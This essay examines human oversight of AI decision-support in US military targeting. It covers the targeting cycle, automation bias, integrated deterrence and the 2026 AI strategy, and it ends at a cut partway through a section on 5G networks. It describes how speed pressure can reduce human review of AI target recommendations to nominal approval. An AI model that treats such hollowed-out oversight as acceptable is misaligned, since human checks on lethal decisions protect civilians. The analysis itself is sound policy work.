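# Human Oversight of AI-Assisted Military Targeting under Integrated Deterrence

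## How a military target is chosen and where people decide

Military targeting is the process of choosing what to attack, in what order and by what means. In the US armed forces, intelligence analysts, targeting officers, lawyers, weapons crews and the commander responsible for the result follow a written procedure. Software does a growing share of the work. It searches and combines drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals and proposes targets, which a person then approves or rejects. Since 2022 the United States has pursued integrated deterrence, a policy that aims to hold back adversaries by connecting its own and its allies' forces so that they work as one. The military uses this software mainly because connected forces gather more data than analysts can read. Critics doubt the value of human approval for the same reason.

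US commanders follow a six-phase joint targeting cycle ("joint" means that more than one service takes part), set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). The commander states objectives; staff develop and rank targets; they work out which weapons would be effective; the commander approves a list and assigns forces; units plan and fly the missions; and analysts assess the damage. The fifth phase includes a shorter sequence for each strike: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists the same six steps under their everyday name, the "kill chain". Army brigades and divisions use their own four-step version (decide, detect, deliver, assess), which Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, describes in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

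### Planned targets and targets found in the fighting

Much of the choosing happens before any fighting starts. Regional US commands keep databases of possible targets to go with their war plans. For each target, analysts build an electronic folder that records what the place is, what it does for the enemy, exactly where a weapon should land, and which legal issues apply. A target that passes review goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions. A separate no-strike list records hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places. Planning an attack on a target from the joint or restricted list is called deliberate targeting, and the target is then called a planned target. The Air Force usually needs 72 to 96 hours to prepare one day's orders, but a target's folder may be months or years old by then. To allow for this to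 some extent, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want intelligence agencies to have another chance to raise concerns before a strike, especially if considerable time has passed since the target was approved.

The review has two parts, vetting and validation. In target vetting, intelligence agencies check that the information behind a target is accurate. In validation, staff confirm that an attack would fit the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that tell a force when it may fire. Every target must be validated, but vetting is optional. Because the agencies lack the staff to vet everything, the Joint Chiefs reserve vetting for targets that analysts could easily mistake for something else, or that may have civilian as well as military uses. A target can therefore pass as lawful based on facts that nobody outside the staff who wrote its folder has checked.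 Even when the agencies do vet a target, their findings do not bind the commander.

Dynamic targeting covers targets identified too late for the day's orders. The U.S. Air Force warns that staff may have to complete it in minutes. The same general standard of diligence applies, but forces may attack a target with a less detailed description of it than they would have for a planned one. The distinction between planned and dynamic targets depends on time and has little to do with whether the target moves. Planners can schedule an attack on a mobile target, and a building can become urgent overnight. Truck-mounted missile launchers fall somewhere between the two categories. The Joint Chiefs treat them as the standard example of a target "known but not located". Planners know that the enemy has them and may have agreed weeks ago to strike any they find, but do not know where they are now.

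### One launcher, six steps

For example, a drone might be looking for such a launcher along a stretch of road that intelligence staff picked because launchers would probably use it. A long vehicle under netting pulls into an orchard 300 metres from a village, and an analyst, or a program that scans the video, marks it. This is the *find* step. The staff can pursue the vehicle at once, pass it to the planners for another day, go on looking, or drop it. Watching the most likely places is sensible, but it means that the analyst who sees the long shape was already expecting a launcher.

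To *fix* the target, intelligence staff turn other sensors on it and combine the results. They need a positive identification, coordinates accurate enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the vehicle will stay. If the drone is the only sensor nearby, someone has to decide whether to pull another away from its assigned task. The air commander may decide this, but staff in the operations centre often have the authority to do so. This step matters most for the later ones, which largely take the identification as their starting point.

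During the *track* step, sensor operators keep the vehicle in view. If they lose it under trees, they must fix it again and perhaps find it again, and they risk mistaking a different truck on the far side for the original.

Most of the people involved come in at the *target* step, which is often the longest. A targeting officer proposes a weapon and a fuze setting. Trained staff estimate the harm to the village. Someone checks the no-strike list. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the rules of engagement and the law of war, including the proportionality rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The commander makes the decision. This commander may be several ranks below the general in charge, because the joint force commander can delegate approval to the air commander, who can delegate it again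 to the chief of the combat operations division. Some sensitive targets go to an authority above the joint force commander for approval.

In the *engage* step the order goes to a crew, who must receive and understand it. Identification continues during this step. If the netting slips and the vehicle turns out to be a well-drilling rig, the law of war requires the crew to cancel or suspend the attack. Afterwards analysts *assess* the damage and recommend whether to strike again.

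When the aircraft that spots the vehicle is armed, finding and fixing may happen almost together, and the Joint Chiefs accept that the remaining steps may then go through "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

### Software that advises and weapons that select

A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions for a person, who then decides. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides its uses into describing, predicting and recommending. For the launcher, the software would flag the shape in the video, estimate where it will drive next, and put it at the top of a list with a suitable weapon. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need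 not contain any artificial intelligence, and some definitions include landmines. Autonomous weapons act only at the execution stage of the targeting cycle, whereas decision support can also be used earlier, to help make target lists, and later, to help assess damage.

An autonomous weapon that misidentifies the drilling rig as a launcher fires on the rig, but the same mistake by decision-support software causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

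A decision-support system always has a person "in the loop" on paper, because a system that could launch a missile on its own recommendation would by definition be an autonomous weapon. The presence of an approver shows which kind of system it is, but is no evidence of how well the approver judges.

A human *in the loop* must approve each action, while a human *on the loop* watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, because they are tired, busy with another screen or unsure, the weapon does not fire in the first case but does in the second. The same machine can work both ways. For example, the Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator must order the engagement, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself and an operator can at most supervise. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from such cases that the line between advice and autonomy depends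 as much on configuration and orders as on the equipment.

People in the field use the two phrases loosely. Crifasi wants commanders to remain the final arbiters of lethal force and calls this "human-on-the-loop", although a commander who must approve any use of force is "in the loop" in the usual sense. The standard in US policy, under Directive 3000.09, is instead "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

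In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, Dorsey (2025) doubts that a human approver will catch the errors in decision-support software, because the software may already have shaped what that person sees and how they weigh it. She describes the usual reasoning that these errors are not critical because a person will catch them, which has made decision support look like the safer technology.

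### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, the software labels the drilling rig a launcher, and the analyst confirms the label even though the derrick is visible in a clear picture. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Suppose the vehicle really is a launcher, and a bus stops beside it a minute before the strike. The tracking program has no alarm for buses. The operator could see the bus on the video feed, but is waiting for an alarm and lets the strike go ahead.

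Algorithm aversion is the opposite error: rejecting machine advice that is correct or more reliable than one's own judgment. An officer whom the software misled last week may overrule it today when it correctly identifies the vehicle as a drilling rig, and the strike still destroys the rig. So a force cannot protect the village just by telling its officers to distrust the computer. Experiments can measure how often people make each error.

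A high approval rate is a reason to suspect that an officer trusts a system more than its accuracy warrants, but it isn't proof. An officer who approves 100 recommendations out of 100 is correct to do so if all 100 are right. To show bias, an observer needs to know how many of the recommendations were wrong and what the officer could have noticed at the time.

### What a real check needs

A person can approve every strike sincerely and by the rules and still contribute very little to the decision. Their approval works as a check only if they have time, information from outside the AI system, and the practical power to refuse.

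Lack of time is the most familiar problem. The Air Force warns that a compressed decision cycle brings more risk, because staff cannot coordinate in detail and may give less thought to matters such as the fuze or the direction of attack. Its remedy is to carry out steps at the same time, but the lawyer may then be reviewing a strike on a vehicle that the analysts have not finished identifying. Software might ease the time pressure. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a program that sifts information can free its user for harder thinking, and Dorsey accepts that such tools can in some cases help to protect civilians. The benefit depends on whether the commander uses the time saved to check the vehicle again or to move on to the next target. Crifasi, summing up research on the subject, names time as the most compelling measure of how well AI performs in targeting, and a staff that judges its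 software by speed will probably move on to the next target.

A less obvious requirement is information beyond the software's own output. Suppose the software marks 100 vehicles as launchers and is right about 90. An officer who sees only the marks and the coordinates cannot tell which ten are mistakes. Approving all 100 would cause ten wrong strikes, and refusing ten at random would prevent, on average, one wrong strike and nine right ones. If a separate source, perhaps a report from someone who knows the village, lets the officer identify half of the mistakes, the wrong strikes fall from ten to five. The source has to be separate because three reports that all trace back to one drone detection count as one. Vetting by outside agencies can provide this separate check for planned targets, when the commander asks for it, but there is unlikely to be time for vetting if a launcher may leave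 in ten minutes.

It also helps when a targeting system can give reasons for its results. Crifasi reports on a study that ruled out two machine-learning methods for targeting because they could not explain their results. He treats this as a legal obstacle as well as a technical one, since the commander is responsible for judging necessity and proportionality. In a related warning in 2018, the Joint Chiefs of Staff classed targeting automation as decision-support technology and told staffs to "avoid the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise".

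Even an officer with time and good information may not be able to say no. The people who know the details tend not to be the ones with the power to refuse. The analyst who noticed the derrick can only pass the doubt upward, the lawyer can only advise, and the commander who can refuse has probably seen only a summary. The Air Force reasonably tells commanders to weigh the dangers of a strike against the harm to their own forces if they do not attack in time, but a mistaken refusal tends to be easier to see than a mistaken strike. If the launcher fires on a base that evening, everyone will know who let it go, whereas if the crew destroys a drilling rig, the truth may take weeks to come out and may never reach the officer who approved the strike. Blanchard and Bruun see the safeguard in users' ability to challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output, but for most people in the chain that ability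 depends on their rank and on what happened to the last person who tried.

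## Integrated deterrence in the 2022 US defense strategy

US targeting staffs work fast partly because of a theory about how to prevent wars. According to the theory, a country will not invade if it expects to fail because an opposing force can find and hit its ships and missile launchers within hours. The Department of Defense's *2022 National Defense Strategy* made a broader version of this theory official policy under the name integrated deterrence.

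### Denial and cost

Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail. Deterrence by cost imposition, or punishment, means convincing the attacker that even a successful attack would bring consequences that outweigh the gains. Anti-ship missiles on a threatened coast mainly serve denial, while sanctions and, at the extreme, nuclear retaliation are means of punishment.

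A small model shows the difference. An attacker goes ahead if

*pG − C > R*

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is what success would be worth, *C* is the expected cost of the war and *R* is the value of leaving things as they are. Suppose, in invented units, that an island is worth 100 to an attacker, who puts the chance of taking it at 0.6, expects the war to cost 30 and values continued peace at 10. Attacking is worth 60 − 30 = 30, so the attacker goes ahead. If the defender's missiles bring the attacker's estimate of success down to 0.3, attacking is worth nothing and peace is the better choice. That is denial. A threat of sanctions that raised the expected cost from 30 to 55 would also be enough, because 60 − 55 leaves only 5.

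All these quantities are the attacker's own estimates, so strength that the attacker does not know about does not affect them. An attacker who expects peace to go badly is also hard to deter by any means. The Department of Defense similarly tells planners to consider how competitors perceive US combat strength and how those competitors expect the status quo to develop if they do not use force.

The strategy favours denial especially where an adversary could seize territory quickly. Once an invader holds the territory, the defender has to decide whether to carry out its threat despite the losses it would suffer, and the invader may have guessed that the defender will not.

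### From Austin's speeches to the strategy

Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, set out integrated deterrence in his first major speech, in Hawaii on 30 April 2021. He urged the military to become able to act at the "speed of war", according to KVIA's *Defense secretary lays out vision of future in first major speech*. The concept already included AI, which Eurasia Review's *Defense Secretary Austin Says 'Integrated Deterrence' Is Cornerstone Of US Defense* lists with quantum computing among the technologies he hoped would make adversaries think twice.

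On 13 July 2021, Austin spoke at a summit of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that had found the United States unprepared to compete with China in AI. He described integrated deterrence as a mix of technology, operational concepts and capabilities "all woven together in a networked way". He also announced nearly $1.5 billion over five years for the Pentagon's AI centre and said more than 600 AI projects were under way, according to Defense One's *SecDef Teases New Deterrence Strategy, Vows Billions More for AI* (2021). In his remark closest to targeting, reported in Breaking Defense's *SecDef Austin Commits US To 'Responsible AI'* (2021), Austin said AI could play a critical role in all four areas of the military's new warfighting concept, including joint fires (the combined use of several services' weapons) and Joint All-Domain Command and Control.

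The Pentagon later added "Combined" to the name Joint All-Domain Command and Control to include allies, and now uses the abbreviation CJADC2. Officials sum up the concept as "sense, make sense, act". Sensors from any service collect data, staff and software use it to work out what is where, and a commander's order goes to whichever unit can best carry it out. An Air Force drone might spot a missile launcher, a satellite confirm it and an Army rocket battery fire on it, without anyone retyping coordinates from one system into another. CJADC2 is a goal with many programs under it, including 5G trials at US bases for the connections and the Maven Smart System for much of the "make sense" step.

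Austin repeated the idea in Singapore on 27 July, calling it a "new, 21st-century vision" for the region, Janes reported. Before the strategy came out, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, told a conference that the concept "will inform almost everything that we do", according to Garamone's *Concept of Integrated Deterrence Will Be Key to National Defense Strategy*.

The Department of Defense published the full unclassified strategy on 27 October 2022. It defines integrated deterrence as "working seamlessly across warfighting domains, theaters, the spectrum of conflict", every instrument of national power, and the whole alliance network. The purpose is to reduce "competitors' perceptions of the net benefits of aggression relative to restraint", which is close to the inequality above.

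The Department of Defense's *2022 NDS Fact Sheet* (2022) acknowledges that deterrence "is not new". The strategy broadened deterrence and added resilience to denial and cost imposition as ways of deterring. Resilience is the ability to keep fighting through a disruption and recover from it. For example, an enemy has less reason to open a war by shooting at satellites if there are many of them rather than a few large ones. Resilience matters more as forces become more connected, because a force that depends on its network can lose a great deal when the network fails.

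### Why deterrence would need software that proposes targets

The strategy contains no single passage that argues from deterrence to machine-assisted targeting. A reader can reconstruct the argument from the strategy and the officials' speeches:

1. An adversary that expects to fail will not attack.
2. To make an attack fail, US and allied forces must find and strike many targets quickly.
3. Their sensors collect more data than people can sort.
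4. Machines must therefore do the sorting.
5. People still make the decisions, so the strikes stay lawful and under control.

The Department of Defense says almost explicitly that adversaries show restraint when they expect aggression to fail, but this holds only for an adversary that finds peace tolerable. In the chapter on force planning, the Department also promises to "improve the speed and accuracy of detection and targeting" in order to deny aggression. It does not say that there would be many targets, but this is a fair inference, because the Department is worried about a rapid seizure of territory, and an invasion force has many ships, launchers and radars.

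Data overload is also an inference. The closest the Department of Defense comes to describing it is an observation that operations "increasingly rely on data-driven technologies and integration of diverse data sources", which does not mean that forces have too much data. Overload is a plausible reason for buying the software, but it does not follow that machines *must* sort the data, because a force could also hire more analysts or collect more selectively. The Department promised to bring its data, software and AI efforts together and deliver them to the forces faster. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for US nuclear forces, goes a little further in a speech on its website, presenting AI-enabled decision-support tools as a way for leaders to respond to complex, time-sensitive scenarios and saying that this work supports integrated deterrence.

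Officials said that people would stay in charge. STRATCOM describes its tools as "human-led". According to Breaking Defense, Austin said at the July 2021 summit that AI would not change the US commitment to the laws of war, and he promised to "adjust, improve, or even disable" any system that did not work as intended. But neither Austin nor STRATCOM explained how the person approving recommendations would catch bad ones at the speed that denial requires.

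If people cannot sort the data, it is not obvious how they can check a machine that has sorted it. The best reply is that checking the machine's selections is easier than searching all the data, but such checks are better at catching false alarms than at catching what the machine left out. Suppose sensors deliver 10,000 images overnight and the software marks 40 as possible launchers. One analyst can examine 40 images in a morning and may well notice that one of the supposed launchers is a drilling rig. But the analyst has not seen the other 9,960 images. If one of them shows children arriving at the building next door, the person approving the strike will not know unless someone, or some program, looked for reasons not to strike.

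Each minute a reviewer spends looking for contrary evidence slows the targeting that is supposed to deter the adversary. A force might still deter effectively if reviews took twenty minutes instead of two, but the strategy does not specify how fast targeting must be.

### Vagueness and smaller forces

That silence fits a wider complaint. The United States Studies Centre's *What is in Trump's new National Defense Strategy* recalls that some experts found integrated deterrence vague and unsuited to defence planning. If the concept includes every tool, region and partner, it is hard to name anything it excludes. Brookings' *There is a lot to like in the 2022 National Defense Strategy*, a mostly favourable review, concedes that readers who want clear priorities "will find it unfulfilling".

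A defender of the strategy can reply that it sets out separate plans for separate adversaries. Against China, for example, the Department of Defense emphasises denial and the resilience of US systems, whereas against North Korea it relies on forces stationed nearby, missile defence and the nuclear threat. These passages narrow the concept but do not make it measurable. The unclassified 2022 strategy contains no numbers except dates, according to *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. A staff that wants faster targeting can therefore always cite the strategy, because it sets no standard for when targeting is fast enough.

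Other critics objected to the concept itself. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, argues that it gave the Pentagon the job of coordinating the rest of the government when it should have been preparing to fight and win wars. Some Republicans in Congress, including Representative Mike Gallagher, suspected that the administration would substitute sanctions, allies and technology for ships and aircraft. In remarks that U.S. Indo-Pacific Command published, Kahl answered that the US military "needs to remain the most potent military in the world — and it will", with financial and political power as additional tools. This was a statement of intent that could be checked only against budgets. The dispute matters for oversight because a force that relies on software to make up for a shortage of ships has more to lose if it distrusts the software.

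### An advantage that the adversary cannot see

Satellite pictures can reveal a new missile battery but not an improvement in the software that sorts those pictures. In the model, software that halves the time needed to find a launcher does not deter an attacker until the attacker lowers its estimate of *p*. The Department of Defense accepts the general point, writing that deterrence "depends in part on competitors' understanding of U.S. intent and capabilities".

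The Pentagon can make the advantage visible through exercises, public statements and actual strikes. An adversary doesn't need to know how the program works if it has watched US forces hit hundreds of targets in a few days. But if the Pentagon shows too much, an adversary can learn what the software looks for and build decoys or change its habits. Officials can also correctly answer that hidden software still helps win a war that deterrence has failed to prevent, and the strategy lists prevailing in conflict among its priorities. But that is an argument for military effectiveness, not deterrence.

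The Department of Defense calls for feedback loops to show how adversaries perceive and respond to US actions. These could reveal a change in an adversary's behaviour after the signal. It would be much harder to show that software had caused the change, since an adversary that stays at peace may never have planned to attack.

### The Chinese counterpart

The 2022 National Defense Strategy presented integrated deterrence as a response to China. It argued that the United States needs a holistic response because its competitors, "particularly the PRC", pursue holistic strategies. Chinese officers write of "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps to gather information, make plans and control weapons, as the stage after the "informatized" warfare of networks and precision weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon.

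In its 2022 report on Chinese military power, the Pentagon described a Chinese concept called "multi-domain precision warfare". Chinese forces would use a network with big data and AI to quickly find weak points in the US military system, then combine forces from several domains to strike them. This closely resembles the American "sense, make sense, act".

Some Chinese writing starts from much the same premises about speed and overload as the American argument but reaches a different conclusion about who will make decisions. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, describes an article by Chen Hanghui of the army's command college. Chen expected combat to become so fast that the human brain could no longer keep up and commanders would have to hand much of the decision-making to machines. This was one officer's forecast, not Chinese policy. But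 it challenges the American assurance that people will still decide, because the pace of battle that forces a military to let machines sort data could also force it to let them make decisions. The American case relies on law and policy to explain why machines would stop at sorting data.

### The fear of being struck first

When two militaries plan to find and hit each other's most important assets quickly, each has a reason to act first. In a speech reported by Joint Base San Antonio, Air Force General Charles Q. Brown, an advocate of integrated deterrence, warned that new technologies could "shorten viable response times in the event of an attack" and upset the balance on which global security relies. Brown was speaking of new technologies in general, but his warning applies to fast targeting.

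Denial could also backfire in the earlier model, where it lowered the value of attacking to 0, below the 10 that the attacker placed on peace. Suppose the same fast targeting makes the attacker fear a surprise strike on its launchers, an outcome it values at −40, and that in a crisis it puts the chance of such a strike at 30%. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5. Attacking, at 0, is now the better option, even though the attacker still expects the attack will probably fail.

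The 2022 National Defense Strategy commits the Department of Defense to weigh "crisis stability and escalation risk" when it develops ways to weaken an adversary's ability to project power. It also plans crisis communications with allies and dialogue with competitors. Resilience helps crisis stability too, because an enemy gains less by attacking a network that would survive. But resilient US satellites do not reassure a Chinese commander that Chinese launchers are safe. The commander would need to believe that the United States will not strike first, and software that shortens the time from detection to strike makes that harder to believe.

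This argument rests on incentives, and no war has yet shown that fast targeting software caused either side to strike first. Human review also affects these incentives, which the legal debate tends to overlook. A person who takes an hour to question a warning delays a first strike as well as a mistaken one. An adversary that knows about the delay has a little less to fear, but it may also see the delay as a chance to attack.

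### What survived in 2026

The Trump administration's *2026 National Defense Strategy* does not use the phrase "integrated deterrence." The strategy was issued by the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. CSIS identifies "America First" as the concept that replaced integrated deterrence, and the Stimson Center welcomes the change as a rejection of the older framework.

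The Department of War has kept deterrence by denial and states it more plainly. It plans a "strong denial defense" along the First Island Chain, the line of islands off the Chinese coast that includes Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines. It aims to make clear that any aggression "will fail and is therefore not worth attempting in the first place". Allies remain essential, but the Department now stresses that they should pay and do more. It also wants wider contacts with the Chinese military to support stability and de-escalation, which at least partly addresses the worry about a first strike.

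DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy 'barely mentions technology'* (2026) counts more than 70 references to technology in the 2022 strategy and one in its successor. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told the publication that AI "appears once — for factories, not warfighting" in the new strategy, and said this omission cedes the innovation race. Someone who read only the two strategies might conclude that the Pentagon had lost interest in machine-assisted intelligence.

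On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). One of its seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which covers the whole targeting cycle. Another, Project Grant, is meant to turn deterrence from "static postures and speculation" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The memo doesn't explain how, but the wording suggests that officials still want evidence of what deters. Hegseth also ordered that the newest commercial models reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. The military's reliance on machines for intelligence and targeting therefore continued, and probably grew, without the phrase "integrated deterrence" that had once helped to justify it.

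The assurance about control changed more. Austin had promised to disable systems that misbehaved, but Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. Defense One's headline, *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), is one interpretation of the shift. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano of the National Defense University see the wider push to put commercial language models on military networks as a change in who holds decision-making authority.

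The memo keeps lawfulness as a limit. The Department of War wants AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", which excludes an unlawful strike regardless of what software proposed it. But the memo does not require a person to review the software's recommendations. Existing rules on human judgment still apply unless someone changes or waives them, and the memo creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. It also makes speed of deployment, cycle time and rates of use the measures of success. A program manager judged on those measures has little reason to ask how often users were right to overrule a tool.

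## 5G trials at US bases and the path from sensor to commander

Data has to travel from a sensor to a computer and then to a screen before software can propose a target or an officer can reject one. In 2020 the Pentagon began paying for trials of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile-phone technology, at bases across the United States. It wanted data to arrive faster, and it wanted commanders to be able to leave the large, fixed buildings from which they run air campaigns, because an enemy knows where those buildings are.

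### What 5G offers a military

A 5G device exchanges radio signals with a nearby mast, which a cable or another radio link connects to the rest of the network. Earlier generations worked the same way, but 5G carries more data, with less delay, for more devices at once. *5G & Edge Computing* (Molinari, 2023), an Air Force captain's case for the technology, cites a peak rate of 10 gigabits per second and an end-to-end delay of 5 milliseconds. These are best-case figures, and hills, distance and other users slow real networks.

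Latency, the wait before data starts to arrive, is easy to confuse with capacity, the amount that arrives each second once it has started. A lorry full of hard disks has high capacity but also high latency, because none of the data arrives until the end of the drive.

A private 5G network admits only users its owner has approved. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 *Private 5G Deployment Strategy*, bases should use commercial networks where they can, because private ones cost more, and build their own only where security, coverage or the mission requires it. An operator can also reserve part of a network for one use, which is called network slicing, so that drone video isn't interrupted when several hundred soldiers call home. The military could run its own services on a slice of a commercial network, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Using 5G to Create a ‘Disaggregated and Distributed’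 AOC*. James Beutel, then the Air Force's deputy chief technology officer, doubted that many phone companies would want to follow troops to the front, so the military would have to own the network there.

Edge computing means processing data near the sensor instead of in a distant data centre. A server in a truck beside the mast might search drone video for missile launchers and send on only what it finds. This doesn't require 5G, since the same truck could use a satellite dish.

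### One image from camera to screen

Suppose the drone from the earlier example takes a 12-megabyte photograph of the long vehicle under netting. A processor on the drone may compress the image or search it for vehicles, but CSIS's *Battle Networks and the Future Force* notes that small aircraft often lack the space and power for this. The drone's radio then sends the image to a mast on a trailer. This takes about one second at 100 megabits per second, but 96 seconds at 1 megabit per second, which may be all that a weak or jammed link can carry.

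The image passes from the mast to the edge server, where a program marks the vehicle as a probable launcher. The server sends the result to the command post, where other software adds it to a map. An analyst sees a new symbol, opens it and looks at the picture. Without the edge server, the data would have to go to a distant computer and out again. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Defence and Security that on an ordinary phone network that trip can take seconds or minutes.

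An edge server can send the analyst the whole image, or only a few hundred bytes containing a label, a time and coordinates. The short message gets through a bad link but omits the image. If the software has labeled a derrick "launcher", an analyst who receives only that word cannot notice the mistake. Edge computing therefore saves capacity partly by removing evidence the analyst needs to check the label, unless the designers attach at least a cropped picture and let the analyst request the full image.

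### The trial at Nellis

The Department of Defense's *DOD Announces $600 Million for 5G Experimentation and Testing at Five Installations*, from October 2020, describes the first batch of trials. Two bases would test 5G in warehouses, one in augmented reality training, and one would test ways for mobile phones and Air Force radars to share frequencies. Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada would test dispersed command posts. Later batches included wireless command posts at Fort Irwin and Camp Pendleton. An official quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD's Next Steps for 5G Military Deployment* hoped to get rid of the cables that fill a combat operations centre.

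Nellis was the only one of the first five bases specifically ordered to find uses for 5G in combat, according to Soliz in *DoD, Warfare Center partner to introduce 5G technology at Nellis AFB*. Its $22 million contract with AT&T was less than 4% of the $600 million. The plan allowed 36 months to build a fixed network on the base, make it mobile and extend it to the test range.

The Air Force wanted to break up the air operations centre, the building where staff assign aircraft and monitor missions. Colonel Mike Driscoll, who coordinated the trial, had spent two years in such a centre in South Korea with hundreds of others, and described it to Defence and Security as "easily targetable" by bombs, missiles or hackers. He wanted to scatter its work among mobile networks that an enemy could not locate, and have each officer carry a tablet showing the same picture. Soliz reports him as saying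 that 5G would improve the connections between sensors and command posts but would not replace battle management or command systems.

The early results had more to do with setting up equipment than with command. Beutel said that by April 2021 crews at Nellis could put up a portable mast and take it down in less than an hour. During the first phase, the vehicles with 5G antennas still relied on fibre-optic cable, and Driscoll's next step was to disconnect the vehicles from it. In December 2021, the commanders of US air forces in Europe and the Pacific received a briefing inside a ground station at the base. Keiser (2021) photographed the briefing for *Nellis hosts USAFWC 5G program demonstrations*.

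There is much less public evidence about what happened next. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Progress in Implementing Secure Fifth-Generation Wireless Communications Technologies* (2025) covered a program that had grown to 14 bases. The auditors could not measure its progress because the Pentagon's plan had no consistent timelines, milestones or measures of success. Officials counted a trial as successful when part of the military took over the prototype, and the auditors named one such case, the Marine Corps warehouse in Albany, Georgia. They listed mobile command vehicles among the trials but gave no result for them. Officials provided no summary of lessons from the trials they had ended.

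The lack of published results does not mean the trials failed. Molinari wrote in 2023 that a special operations air unit had developed and successfully tested a mobile command system, but he treated connecting it to a 5G network as a future step. The Air Force also kept pursuing mobile command, and in May 2025 it sent airmen to Nellis for almost two weeks to test a deployable air operations centre, as described in Air Forces Southern's *Airmen demonstrate agile C2 capabilities in simulated contested environment*. Still, nobody has published evidence for the claim that mattered most to commanders, that dispersed staffs on 5G made better or faster decisions than staffs in one building.

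### What was in service by 2026

Money for the Pentagon's 5G development program fell from $428 million in 2021 to a request of $64 million for 2026, according to HigherGov's *Next Generation Information Communications Technology (5G)*. Some of that decline is to be expected as trials end. The office responsible has another $500 million to spend from fiscal year 2027, but its director, Thomas Rondeau, told GovCon Wire in *The Pentagon’s 5G/FutureG Office Received $500M From the OBBBA. Now What?* that the priorities are software for 6G and using networks as sensors. Separately, the Pentagon aims to have 5G at all its bases by the end of 2028.

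Edge computing seems to have reached combat units sooner than 5G. In September 2026 the Army's III Armored Corps began replacing a network dating from 2004 with the first parts of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) lists satellite antennas, tools that manage network traffic, and servers that process data near the front, but no 5G masts. The corps received two of the system's four layers, with those for data and applications to follow. In October the Army signed a contract with the defence company Anduril, worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, to extend the system to more units (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

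Much military data still travels by satellite or over older tactical data links. Aircraft and ships exchange tracks over Link 16, and ground units report their positions through Blue Force Tracker. Many of these systems cannot exchange data directly. In 2021 the Air Force was using U-2 spy planes to translate between its F-22 and F-35 fighters, which could not communicate directly with each other. Satellites remain necessary because a drone far behind enemy lines has no friendly mast nearby. A signal takes about 0.25 seconds to travel up to a satellite in high (geostationary) orbit and back, and more than 0.5 seconds if it has to pass between several of them. CSIS puts the delay for low orbits at about 0.01 seconds, so a military can have short delays without 5G. *The case for defense 5G on the battlefield* (De Looper, 2026) presents 5G as an addition to tactical radios rather than a replacement.

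### Where the time goes

The following illustrative delay budget assumes that a staff takes 15 minutes to review a proposed target and that a new network cuts latency from 500 to 20 milliseconds.

| Step | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Network delay | 0.5 s | 0.02 s |
| Human review | 900 s | 900 s |
| Total | 900.5 s | 900.02 s |

The new network saves 0.48 seconds, or about 0.05% of the total time. A truck driving at 60 km/h covers 8 metres in half a second and 15 kilometres in 15 minutes. Short delays matter in air and missile defence, where computers continuously track fast objects, but they hardly matter when a staff takes 15 minutes to make a decision.

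Capacity makes more difference. If the 12-megabyte image took 96 seconds to send and now takes one, the staff saves about a tenth of the total time. A better network can also improve the review itself. If the staff spends five of the 15 minutes waiting for a picture from another angle, and that picture now arrives in seconds, they can decide sooner or use the five minutes to examine it.

Molinari makes a much bolder claim, that linking sensors to weapons will cut targeting and decision-making "from minutes, down to mere seconds". In his example, a sensor identifies a target, which appears in a list on a controller's map. The controller approves sending a munition that is already circling nearby, receives a message that the munition is aiming at the correct area, and presses a button to attack, all within seconds of the first detection. Sending data over the network never took most of the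 time, so nearly all of the saving comes from reducing human review to two approvals on a screen.

Faster links also increase the number of items that reach the reviewer. Suppose one reviewer spends 15 minutes on each item and can handle four an hour. On the old network, three items arrive each hour, and the reviewer keeps up. The new network connects more drones and a program searches every frame, so twelve arrive each hour. The backlog grows by eight items an hour and reaches 64 by the end of an eight-hour shift. The unit can bring in two more reviewers, let software decide which items a person sees, or cut each review to five minutes. Trained reviewers are scarce, and shorter reviews have no effect that anyone will notice that day. Units will therefore tend to feel pressure to shorten reviews, even if nobody orders a lower standard.

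### How a network can mislead

When a link fails completely, staff usually notice. Partial failures are more dangerous for targeting, because the screen goes on showing something.

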